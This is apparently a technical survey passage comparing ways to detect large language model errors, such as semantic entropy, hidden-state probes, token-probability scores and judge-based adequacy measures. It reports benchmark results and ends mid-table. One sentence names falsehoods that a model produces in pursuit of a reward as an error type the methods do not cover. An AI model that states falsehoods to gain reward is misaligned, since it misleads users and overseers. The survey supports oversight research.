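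Temperature also changed the result. Semantic entropy did best at an intermediate temperature on both datasets, but at high temperatures on CoQA it did worse than length-normalised entropy. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the equivalence judgements at a temperature of 1.5 and found only 61% correct, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures. Many of the answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, so the entailment test had no sensible meanings to compare.

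### Confabulations and the 2024 experiments

In the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues narrow the claim about what the method detects. "Hallucination" had come to cover almost any false output, so they use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the prompt is identical. They exclude errors the model repeats because its training data contained them, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Semantic entropy is not meant to detect any of these, and consistent errors in particular leave it low.

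With that restriction, they present the method as a contribution to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check. A confabulated answer can look plausible to a reviewer who sees only one sample, and the disagreement appears only when the model answers again.

The experiments covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The answers were full sentences, averaging 96 characters. For each question, the researchers drew ten answers to compute the score, plus one at a low temperature that GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. A high score therefore means the model is likely to get the question wrong, but the score doesn't test whether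 the marked answer agrees with the ten.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether a proposed answer is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true". Embedding regression trains a simple classifier on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. The count-based version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the weighted one. Semantic entropy's performance varied little between models, from 0.78 to 0.81.

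The advantage over string entropy was 0.10, several times larger than in 2023. Longer answers may explain part of the increase, because a sentence can vary in wording far more than a short phrase, and grouping removes the wording term. But the formula, the models, the entailment test and the marking also changed, and the bugs were gone, so comparing the two papers can't show how much of the increase is due to length.

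In one of the paper's examples, semantic entropy avoided a false alarm. Asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, LLaMA 2 named the industrial sector in several different sentences, and only string entropy flagged the question. In another example, semantic entropy raised a false alarm that string entropy avoided. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings.

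Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a large part of the models' errors, because semantic entropy, which is suited only to confabulations, did better than embedding regression, which can in principle detect any kind of error. But the embedding regression classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset and may have done worse for lack of data, which weakens the inference. The researchers also withheld the passages that accompany some of the datasets because the models made too few errors with them. The mix of errors may be different in a system that gives its model documents to answer from.

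### Splitting a long answer into claims

A paragraph makes many statements, and two paragraphs about the same person will rarely agree on all of them. Treating each paragraph as one meaning would therefore put nearly every sample in its own class. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. This variation reflects uncertainty about the order of the facts, which is again irrelevant to whether they are true.

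Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim into questions. A language model lists the factual claims in the text and writes six questions that each claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The method computes count-based semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method assigns that question the maximum entropy, because identical refusals would otherwise count as agreement.

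They tested this on short biographies GPT-4 had written about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the false claims above the true ones better than an adapted version of P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also gave the highest accuracy among the remaining claims when the system rejected fewer than about 20% of them. When the system rejected more, P(True) did slightly better.

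The sample is small, at 21 biographies, and the procedure requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total, plus the model calls that write the questions and compare the answers. Writing the questions was also the main source of error, since some missed obvious parts of the claim they were supposed to test. For escalation, the procedure lets a reviewer check a particular doubtful claim instead of a whole page.

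### Medical examination questions

Datasets such as TriviaQA have been public for years, so models may have seen the answers in training. Jones, Penny-Dimri and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, instead used a private collection of 1,824 questions based on the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They rewrote multiple-choice items as short-answer questions and dropped any that didn't fit the format or needed an image or table. Of the 1,670 left, they classed 1,080 as factual knowledge and 590 as clinical reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question ten times. A language model then judged whether the answers were equivalent to each other and whether they matched the reference answer.

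About half the answers were right. Semantic entropy beat perplexity in every comparison:

| Questions | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Perplexity (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Part One, mostly recall | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Part Two, mostly reasoning | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Classed as knowledge | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Classed as reasoning | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Answers over 60 characters | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 0.88 | 0.82 |

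Only the last row is inconclusive, because there were few very short answers and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The count-based version reached 0.75 on all questions. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced semantic entropy's score to 0.71 and perplexity's to 0.58, so semantic entropy still led.

The two scores had slightly different targets. For perplexity, the graded answer was the one of the ten with the lowest perplexity. For semantic entropy, it came from the largest class, and a tie for largest counted as wrong. Ties are most likely when the answers scatter, so this rule itself links high semantic entropy with error. The effect was probably modest, since overall accuracy was about the same under both rules, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC under other definitions of a correct answer.

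Three specialists then checked a random subset of 105 questions. Scored against their judgments, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. When all ten answers fell into one class, the specialists accepted that class as correct 90% of the time. When the answers fell into two classes, they accepted the larger one 11% of the time, and when there were more than two, they almost never accepted the largest.

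The 0.97 figure is hard to take at face value. When a question has only one class, the lowest-perplexity answer belongs to that class, so the specialists should have accepted both about equally often. Yet they accepted the lowest-perplexity answer for 57% of these questions and the class for 90%. The two sets of marks evidently measured different things, so comparing 0.97 with 0.57 is little help in judging the two scores. The specialists also found the grouping entirely right for only 30% of the questions, although a score built on imperfect groups still ranked the errors fairly well. The full-set result, 0.76 against 0.62, is the firmer evidence.

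Jones and colleagues base their case for oversight on the scarcity of specialists. They consider expert checking the gold standard, but note that it takes a lot of time and that clinicians differ in their judgements. A score that needs no reference answer could be computed for every response and used to flag unreliable ones for a clinician. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, similarly describes semantic entropy as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows. The examination study supports the claim that the score ranks errors above correct answers. It did not put flagged answers in front of clinicians at work, so how much harm such a gate would prevent is still unknown.

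### The cost of sampling

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing their meanings takes more. OATML puts the total at roughly ten times the compute of an ordinary answer, and suggests that about five samples are enough. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on both papers, called the extra compute "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is reasonable for a medical question, but less so for a system that handles millions of routine requests.

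One way to use fewer samples is to get more information from each. With two samples, the count-based score can only be 0 bits if the answers agree or 1 bit if they don't. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) refines this score using the sequence probabilities. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, that meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, so the entropy must be low even if this is the only answer drawn. If the string has a probability of 0.05, the entropy could still be low or high.

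The method starts with a prior distribution over how the model may divide its probability among meanings and updates it on the sampled answers. It then rules out every division that violates a lower bound on a meaning's probability and averages the entropy over the rest. It keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so questions with a clear answer need few samples. On average, it matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators with 59% of the samples. With only two samples per question, it scored 0.77 on TriviaQA for a small Llama 3.2 model, compared with 0.70 for counting. With five, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78, so the method helps most when few samples are available.

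### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues use a probe to avoid repeated sampling in everyday use. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer while processing a token, and from which it eventually derives the next-token probabilities. If the hidden states already reflect whether the model's answers would differ in meaning, a probe can predict this from a single answer.

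To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues took a set of questions and saved the hidden state from one answer to each. They then sampled ten more answers per question, computed the count-based semantic entropy, and split the questions into a high and a low group at the threshold that made the entropies within each group as uniform as possible. They used logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, to predict the group from the hidden state. With 2,000 training questions, this requires 20,000 sampled answers, but only once. Training requires no reference answers, since the labels are based on how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

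The probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when given the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. A system could therefore escalate a question without generating an answer.

Some of the highest values are less impressive than they seem because the life sciences dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can score well by recognising the type of question. To test whether the probes had learned more than this shortcut, Kossen and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model passages containing the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy also fell, although it had not been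 trained on questions with passages.

For escalation, the more important test is whether the probes predict errors. Kossen and colleagues compared them with accuracy probes, which use the same hidden states but learn from labels of right and wrong answers. On new questions from the training dataset the two kinds were about equal, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03. On datasets that neither had seen in training, the semantic entropy probes were better for every model:

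| Model | Answer length | Lead in AUROC over accuracy probes on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | Short | 0.099 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 0.079 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 0.077 |
| Llama 3 70B | Sentence | 0.062 |
| Llama 2 70B | Sentence | 0.022 |

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on labels that are sometimes wrong. Another possible explanation is that an accuracy probe learns which topics the model is weak on in one dataset, which does not help on another. Their results fit both explanations. Which probe to use therefore depends on whether future questions will resemble a labelled set that the system's operators already have.

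The probes did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and they work only if the operator can access the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models reached over the internet. Later systems have still adopted them. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses such probes to check models that answer from retrieved documents, and reports a loss of precision of about 10% compared with full sampling. Because a probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it inherits the grouping errors in its training labels, and it is unlikely to flag a wrong answer that the model would repeat in all ten samples.

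## The case for token probabilities read more carefully

Semantic entropy removes the effect of differences in wording, but it requires sampling several answers and comparing them with a second model. Other researchers agree that mean entropy and perplexity are flawed scores but argue that a single answer is enough to detect errors. They think the token probabilities already contain most of the evidence about errors, and that the usual scores lose it when they combine values across tokens.

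### An uncertainty measure from one answer

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) starts from proper scoring rules, which statisticians use to grade forecasts. A scoring rule $S(p, y')$ assigns a penalty to a forecast $p$ once the outcome $y'$ is known. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

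A language model's distribution over answers is also a forecast. One can define its uncertainty as the penalty it should expect if the outcomes come from that same distribution:

$$U(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[S(p, y')\big].$$

With the logarithmic rule, $S = -\log p(y' \mid x)$, this is the entropy over strings. Entropy is so familiar that it can look like the only option, but other proper rules give other measures. The zero-one rule gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the answer the forecast ranked first, and 1 otherwise. If $y^*$ is the most probable answer, the outcome matches it with probability $p(y^* \mid x)$, so

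$$U(x) = 0 \cdot p(y^* \mid x) + 1 \cdot \big(1 - p(y^* \mid x)\big) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

Aichberger and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$ because it ranks answers in the same order as the probability and is numerically safer for long ones.

The derivation shows that this measure is as legitimate as entropy, but not that it is better. The zero-one rule is cruder, because it gives the same penalty to every forecast with the same top answer. Aichberger and colleagues leave out uncertainty about the model's parameters, as does most work on entropy.

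Changing the rule also does not solve the problem of wording. Model A, which always answers Paris, still ranks as more uncertain than Model B, which guesses between Paris and Lyon. Applying the zero-one rule to meanings instead of strings would fix this. The uncertainty would then be $1 - p(c^* \mid x)$, where $c^*$ is the most probable meaning, so Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 0.5. But estimating this probability again requires several samples.

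The argument for preferring the new measure is that a maximum is easier to estimate than an average over all possible answers. Let $P_\epsilon$ be the total probability of the answers whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. Then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples are enough to find one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. If these answers have a total probability of 0.3, ten samples give 95% certainty. The corresponding guarantee for entropy is

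$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities an answer can have. With a range of 20 and a tolerance of 1, that comes to 738 samples. Both are worst-case guarantees, and ten samples often estimate entropy better than the second formula suggests.

### Greedy decoding as a shortcut

Even ten samples are unnecessary if ordinary decoding finds the most probable answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and the score adds up the logarithms:

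$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \max_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

In the Scotland example, greedy decoding finds the most probable answer, "It is Edinburgh", but in other cases it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with "The" with probability 0.6 or "Edinburgh" with probability 0.4. "Edinburgh" ends the answer, while "The" has two equally likely continuations. Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends with an answer of probability 0.3, missing "Edinburgh". Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers at each step. In simulations small enough to calculate the true maximum, with at most 100 tokens in the vocabulary and four in the answer, greedy decoding found it in every setting but one, though real vocabularies and answers are far larger.

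Aichberger and colleagues compared the score with five entropy measures, each computed from ten samples at a temperature tuned for the dataset. They used six models from 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, Google searches and school arithmetic. Count-based semantic entropy was the best of the five on average. The AUROCs were:

| Answers | Greedy single-answer score | Count-based semantic entropy |
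|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Full sentences | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The single-answer score was the best measure in 13 of 18 settings. Three of the five losses came from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the one most like a deployed system. The smaller instruction-tuned Llama model did not show this weakness, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Neither score is good on full sentences. Farquhar and colleagues had reported 0.79 for semantic entropy on sentence-length answers, some of them from the same datasets. The models and the grader were different, and the two papers don't show which difference explains the gap.

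If the theory is right, a closer approximation to the most probable answer should give a better score. On trivia questions, greedy answers gave much better scores than randomly sampled ones, and beam search improved them slightly more. But when five-beam search generated the answers for all the datasets, the average AUROC on full sentences fell from 0.62 to 0.57, slightly below count-based semantic entropy at 0.58. Beam search also changed the answers being graded, so the fall isn't entirely due to the score. Still, the score's advantage on full sentences appears to depend on the decoding method. A system that samples the answers it releases would also need an extra greedy run to compute this score, which would then apply to an answer the user may never see.

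### Sums, averages and quantiles

Aichberger and colleagues add up the log-probabilities without dividing by length. Dividing lowered the AUROC in all 18 of their settings, by about 0.01 on most short phrases and by as much as 0.12 on full sentences. They say this is because most tokens in a sentence are nearly certain, so an average hides the few improbable ones that signal an error.

Sums have the opposite fault, because many slightly uncertain tokens can outweigh one very doubtful one. The three answers below are invented. The first two each contain one doubtful fact, a single token with probability 0.1 among tokens with probability 0.99. In the third, every token has probability 0.85, as might happen if the uncertainty were about how to phrase a fact rather than about the fact itself. The scores are in bits.

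| Answer | Sum | Average | Least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, one doubtful | 3.37 | 0.84 | 3.32 |
| 20 tokens, one doubtful | 3.60 | 0.18 | 3.32 |
| 20 tokens, all fairly likely | 4.69 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Escalating by the sum sends the harmless third answer to a reviewer first. Using the average catches the short answer but puts the long one with the doubtful fact last. Only ranking by the least probable token puts both doubtful answers above the harmless one.

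Gupta and colleagues generalise this idea to quantiles. They sort an answer's token log-probabilities and use the value at a chosen position as the score. The 0 quantile is the least probable token. The 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the tokens fall below, so it is low only when even the model's more confident choices are uncertain. They tested these scores for deciding which outputs of a small FLAN-T5 model to pass to a larger one. The table gives the change, relative to escalating at random, in average quality across all escalation rates:

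| Task | Sum | Average | 0 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Classifying sentence pairs (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| French to English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |

No fixed quantile works everywhere. In translation, the 0 quantile picked out repetitive output and unknown characters, which were signs of poor quality. The 0.8 quantile favoured short outputs, since this model was least certain about its early tokens. The longest translations tended to be repetitive, so a correction that removes all influence of length also removes useful evidence.

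The learned rule is a small neural network that takes the quantiles, the sum and the average as inputs. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues trained it to predict whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong. It was the most consistent method, although the plain sum was better on Swahili. Unlike the simpler scores, it requires labelled examples from both models.

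The sum did worse than random escalation on TriviaQA here, but it beat the average throughout the experiments of Aichberger and colleagues, which included TriviaQA. Their experiments measured how well each score found errors, while this one measured answer quality after escalation. Both FLAN-T5 models got most of these trivia questions wrong, so the questions with the least probable answers were probably ones the larger model couldn't answer either. The results therefore don't settle whether sums or averages are better in general.

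### The first token of a short answer

When the answer is a name or a date, a single position may be enough. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), argue that a model commits itself to an answer with its first token, so uncertainty about the fact should already be visible there. Their score takes the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

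$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled distribution. The result is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two candidates gives 0.85, so most values lie near the top of the scale and a threshold has to be chosen with that in mind.

They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main comparison was with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy one. The average AUROCs were:

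| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.791 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.700 |

First-token confidence required generating only one answer, while the agreement scores required eleven. Its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Adding semantic agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average, which suggests that the two mostly detect the same errors.

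Agreement in meaning and agreement in exact wording gave nearly equal results, which shows that the wording varied little on these questions. The experiment is good evidence that sampling is often wasteful for short factual answers, but with so little variation it hardly tests the objection about wording. To find the first token, the method skips spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", but not words such as "It". If the answer were "It is Edinburgh", the method would measure only the model's uncertainty about phrasing.

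Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short English answers from memory and to models of this size. They warn that the score will miss falsehoods the model is confident about, and that a language model graded the answers. They also didn't compare their first-token score with the probability of the whole answer, which Aichberger and colleagues propose, so it isn't clear whether the first token is better.

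### Weighting tokens by relevance

In longer answers, the doubtful fact can be anywhere, and a score needs some way to find it. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, delete each token in turn and use a language model to measure how similar the shortened answer is to the original. The less similar it is, the more relevant the token. If $R_i$ is the relevance of token $i$, the score is

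$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{R_i}{\sum_{n} R_n}\,\big(-\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big).$$

Duan and colleagues give the example of the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. Suppose the four words have probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Then "of" contributes 74% of the sum of negative log probabilities. If the words are weighted by relevance at 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, its share falls to 36%. In answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, Duan and colleagues found that most tokens had low relevance and that these tokens together contributed most of the measured uncertainty.

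Weighting tokens by relevance did not clearly improve on the plain sum. Across four models and two datasets, relevance weighting had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the sum, both averaged over five sampled answers. Because the weights add up to 1, the relevance score is a weighted average, and it did improve on the ordinary average, which reached 0.644. The larger gains in the paper come from a further step that compares the sampled answers with each other.

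### Discounting harmless alternatives

Relevance weighting considers only the token the model produced. A more direct approach is to examine the alternatives and separate those that would change the fact, such as a different year, from those that would change only the wording, such as a synonym. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) does this for each factual claim in a text. It distinguishes uncertainty about what to mention next, how to word it, and which fact to state, and aims to measure only the last.

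Their method, claim-conditioned probability, replaces each word with its ten most probable alternatives and uses an entailment model to compare the results with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning. One that contradicts it counts as a competing fact. The method discards neutral alternatives, on the assumption that they would start a different kind of claim. For a word $w$,

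$$\mathrm{CCP}(w) = \frac{\text{probability of the entailing alternatives}}{\text{probability of the entailing and contradicting alternatives}},$$

where the entailing alternatives include $w$ itself. Function words such as "the" and "in" always get a value of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the values of its words.

Take the sentence "The exhibition opened in 2021", with invented probabilities:

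| Word | Candidates | Plain probability | Claim-conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 (function word) |
| exhibition | exhibition 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| opened | opened 0.6, started 0.3, closed 0.1 | 0.6 | (0.6 + 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.9 |
| in | in 0.6, during 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 (function word) |
| 2021 | 2021 0.5, 2022 0.3, Lisbon 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625 |

The choice between "in" and "during" doesn't affect the score. "Lisbon" is excluded because a place doesn't contradict a year, but "2022" does contradict "2021" and lowers the value to 0.625. The claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.44, and it would be 0.10 if the model were certain of the year. With plain probabilities, these figures are 0.82 and 0.64, so the claim looks doubtful even when the model is certain of the year.

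Fixing the probability of function words at 1 raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66 in one test, but it also ignores uncertainty about words that can change a claim's meaning. The list of function words comes from a standard software library and includes "not", "before" and "after". If a model split its probability between "before 2021" and "after 2021", the split would not raise the uncertainty score.

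Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. When an automatic checker labelled the claims, claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71 across four English-language models, 0.04 to 0.07 above the best alternative for each. On 100 claims checked by people, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for the automatic checker, which could consult Wikipedia. The second result is striking, but the sample is small. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

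### Faster ways to compare candidates

The entailment model has to run for every alternative at every word, which adds running time. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an 8% increase on a GPU, not counting the time needed to split the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues reported a 46% increase for the versions that performed about as well as their own method, Kernel Token Contradiction. Their method added 5.6% on a CPU.

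Their method replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. It lists the tokens that most often appear next to each candidate and treats two candidates as contradictory to the extent that their lists overlap. It therefore rates the prices "699" and "499", which appear next to similar words, as more contradictory than "an" and "the", which have different neighbours. Synonyms could also look contradictory, since they can replace each other in a sentence, but Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found that the method rated synonyms as much less contradictory than other related words. The method ignores the surrounding sentence, so it compares two tokens in the same way wherever they occur.

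The method then puts the probabilities and the comparisons into one matrix and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. For two equally likely candidates, the matrix has the form

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & c \\ c & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0.5 + c$ and $0.5 - c$, where $c$ grows as the candidates become more compatible. If they contradict each other completely, $c$ is 0 and the result is 1 bit, the same as ordinary token entropy. At $c = 0.4$, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. At $c = 0.5$, it is zero.

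Dentan and colleagues evaluated the score on 9,359 claims from 16 models in four languages. Claim-conditioned probability had the higher AUROC overall, but Kernel Token Contradiction did better among the highest-ranked claims. On average, 78% of the flags it needed to catch up to a fifth of the false claims were correct, compared with 69% for claim-conditioned probability. This favours Kernel Token Contradiction when reviewers have time for only a few flags and can accept missing at least four-fifths of the false claims. Removing the Wikipedia comparisons, which leaves ordinary token entropy, lowered the area under the full precision-recall curve from 0.476 to 0.452. Discounting harmless alternatives therefore helped, but most of the performance came from the token probabilities.

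*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) pools the probabilities of alternative tokens that would not have changed the meaning. The method groups the model's vocabulary in advance using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. If the model writes "television", the method adds the probabilities of "TV" and of fragments such as "tele", which could have led to the same word. The uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these pooled probabilities.

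Because the answers stay the same, comparing this score with their plain probability shows what pooling adds. Averaged over six models, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Plain probability | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Pooling improved the result for every model on every dataset. The gains are modest, but the answers are short and pooling at one position covers only part of the variation in wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" begin with tokens that aren't synonyms, so Model A would still look more uncertain than Model B. Claim-conditioned probability can handle this case if the entailment model labels "It's" and "The" as neutral and discards them. But it might also discard the start of "I'm not sure", which a reviewer would want to see.

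### Access to the probabilities

All of these scores require numbers that a commercial provider may not release. They differ in how much they need:

| Score | What the operator needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Greedy single-answer score, relevance weighting | Probability of each token produced |
| First-token confidence | The 100 most probable tokens at one position |
| Claim-conditioned probability | About ten alternatives for every word |
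| Kernel Token Contradiction | The most probable candidates at every position |
| Semantic token clustering | Probabilities over the vocabulary, and the token embeddings |

Aichberger and colleagues write that commercial interfaces typically return the probabilities of the tokens produced, while Cao and colleagues write that closed models typically withhold the full scores and embeddings. Both can be true, since their methods need different information from the model. Partial access can also reduce performance. When Fadeeva and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token, and they suggest this as a reason for their weaker results with GPT-3.5. Using five alternatives instead of ten on an open model lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

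Providers can change what they return from one model to the next, so operators have to check the documentation for the exact model they use. If that model doesn't return token probabilities, operators can still use count-based semantic entropy. Limited access to token probabilities matters less when a small model passes difficult cases to a large one, because that decision requires only the small model's probabilities. An operator who runs an open model as the small model has all of them.

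## The case that neither kind of uncertainty measures correctness

Semantic entropy and the refined token scores are both based on the premise that a model is more likely to be wrong when its outputs vary more. They differ only in which variation they count. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) reject this premise in *Position*, arguing that most current methods measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they match the facts. A model can give several different answers that are all correct, or repeat the same wrong answer every time.

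### Variation without error

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the question "What is a date?" A date can be a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting, so a good model may well give answers that differ in meaning. The table shows four sampled answers from each of three imaginary models. The answers are invented but follow the pattern of the paper's example.

| | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Share adequate |
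|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | a calendar day, a fruit, a romantic meeting, an appointment | 2 | 1 |
| Model D | a calendar day, a fruit, a kind of bird, a unit of weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Model E | a kind of bird (three times), a fruit | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Semantic entropy does not distinguish Model C from Model D, although half of D's answers are nonsense. It is lowest for Model E, which is usually wrong.

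The last column is the measure that Ilia and Aziz propose instead. They call it PROBAR, for the probability of adequate responses. A judge $a$ looks at each of $N$ sampled answers separately and decides whether it is a plausible response under some reasonable reading of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a(x, y_n) = \text{adequate}\big].$$

The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. The judge never compares the answers to each other, so differences in wording and meaning lower the score only when they make an answer inadequate. A high score indicates confidence, so a system would escalate outputs with low scores.

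Ilia and Aziz tested the measure on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, the same family that Kuhn and colleagues had used, so the results come from models that are now old. The first task was to answer questions about a passage, using 123 ambiguous questions and 123 unambiguous ones. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, so the question "What colour was it?" has two good answers. The second task used 1,070 ambiguous questions with no passage supplied. The third was to predict the next word of a passage, and the words people had used to continue it counted as acceptable. For each prompt, Ilia and Aziz drew ten samples and used them to predict whether a single output, usually the greedy answer, was right.

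On the passage questions, both ambiguous and unambiguous, PROBAR had a higher AUROC than entropy over strings, semantic entropy and a version of P(True), apart from one near-tie. Ilia and Aziz suggest that on the unambiguous questions, the judge caught wrong answers that the model was confident in. PROBAR also did best on next-word prediction at every model size, and on the questions answered from memory at every size except 13 billion parameters. The samples for the questions from memory differed mostly in wording, so valid differences in meaning did little to inflate semantic entropy.

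The most informative comparison used only 50 ambiguous passage questions. The researchers themselves grouped the sampled answers by meaning, so the groups were nearly perfect. Semantic entropy still did worse with these groups than PROBAR did with an automatic judge. Better grouping software would therefore not have closed the gap on these questions.

Other parts of the experiment favoured PROBAR. The judges were Mistral models from 2024, newer than the OPT models whose answers they checked, so some of PROBAR's advantage may have come from using a better model. Ilia and Aziz also divided each entropy by its maximum for the number of distinct answers or meanings. An even split between two meanings then gets the same score as an even split among ten, which discards evidence that Kuhn and colleagues had found useful.

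In half of the next-word cases, the model received a randomly chosen passage instead of the right one, to simulate a prompt it couldn't handle. A model may predict the next word in the wrong passage with high confidence, so entropy was unlikely to reveal the swap. A judge that compares the predicted word with the original passage can easily detect it.

### Newer tests with several valid answers

The problem also affects newer models. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions and tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third omits details needed to answer it, so the researchers counted any response other than a request for clarification as wrong.

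They report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the quality of the accepted answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. The averages over the five models were:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
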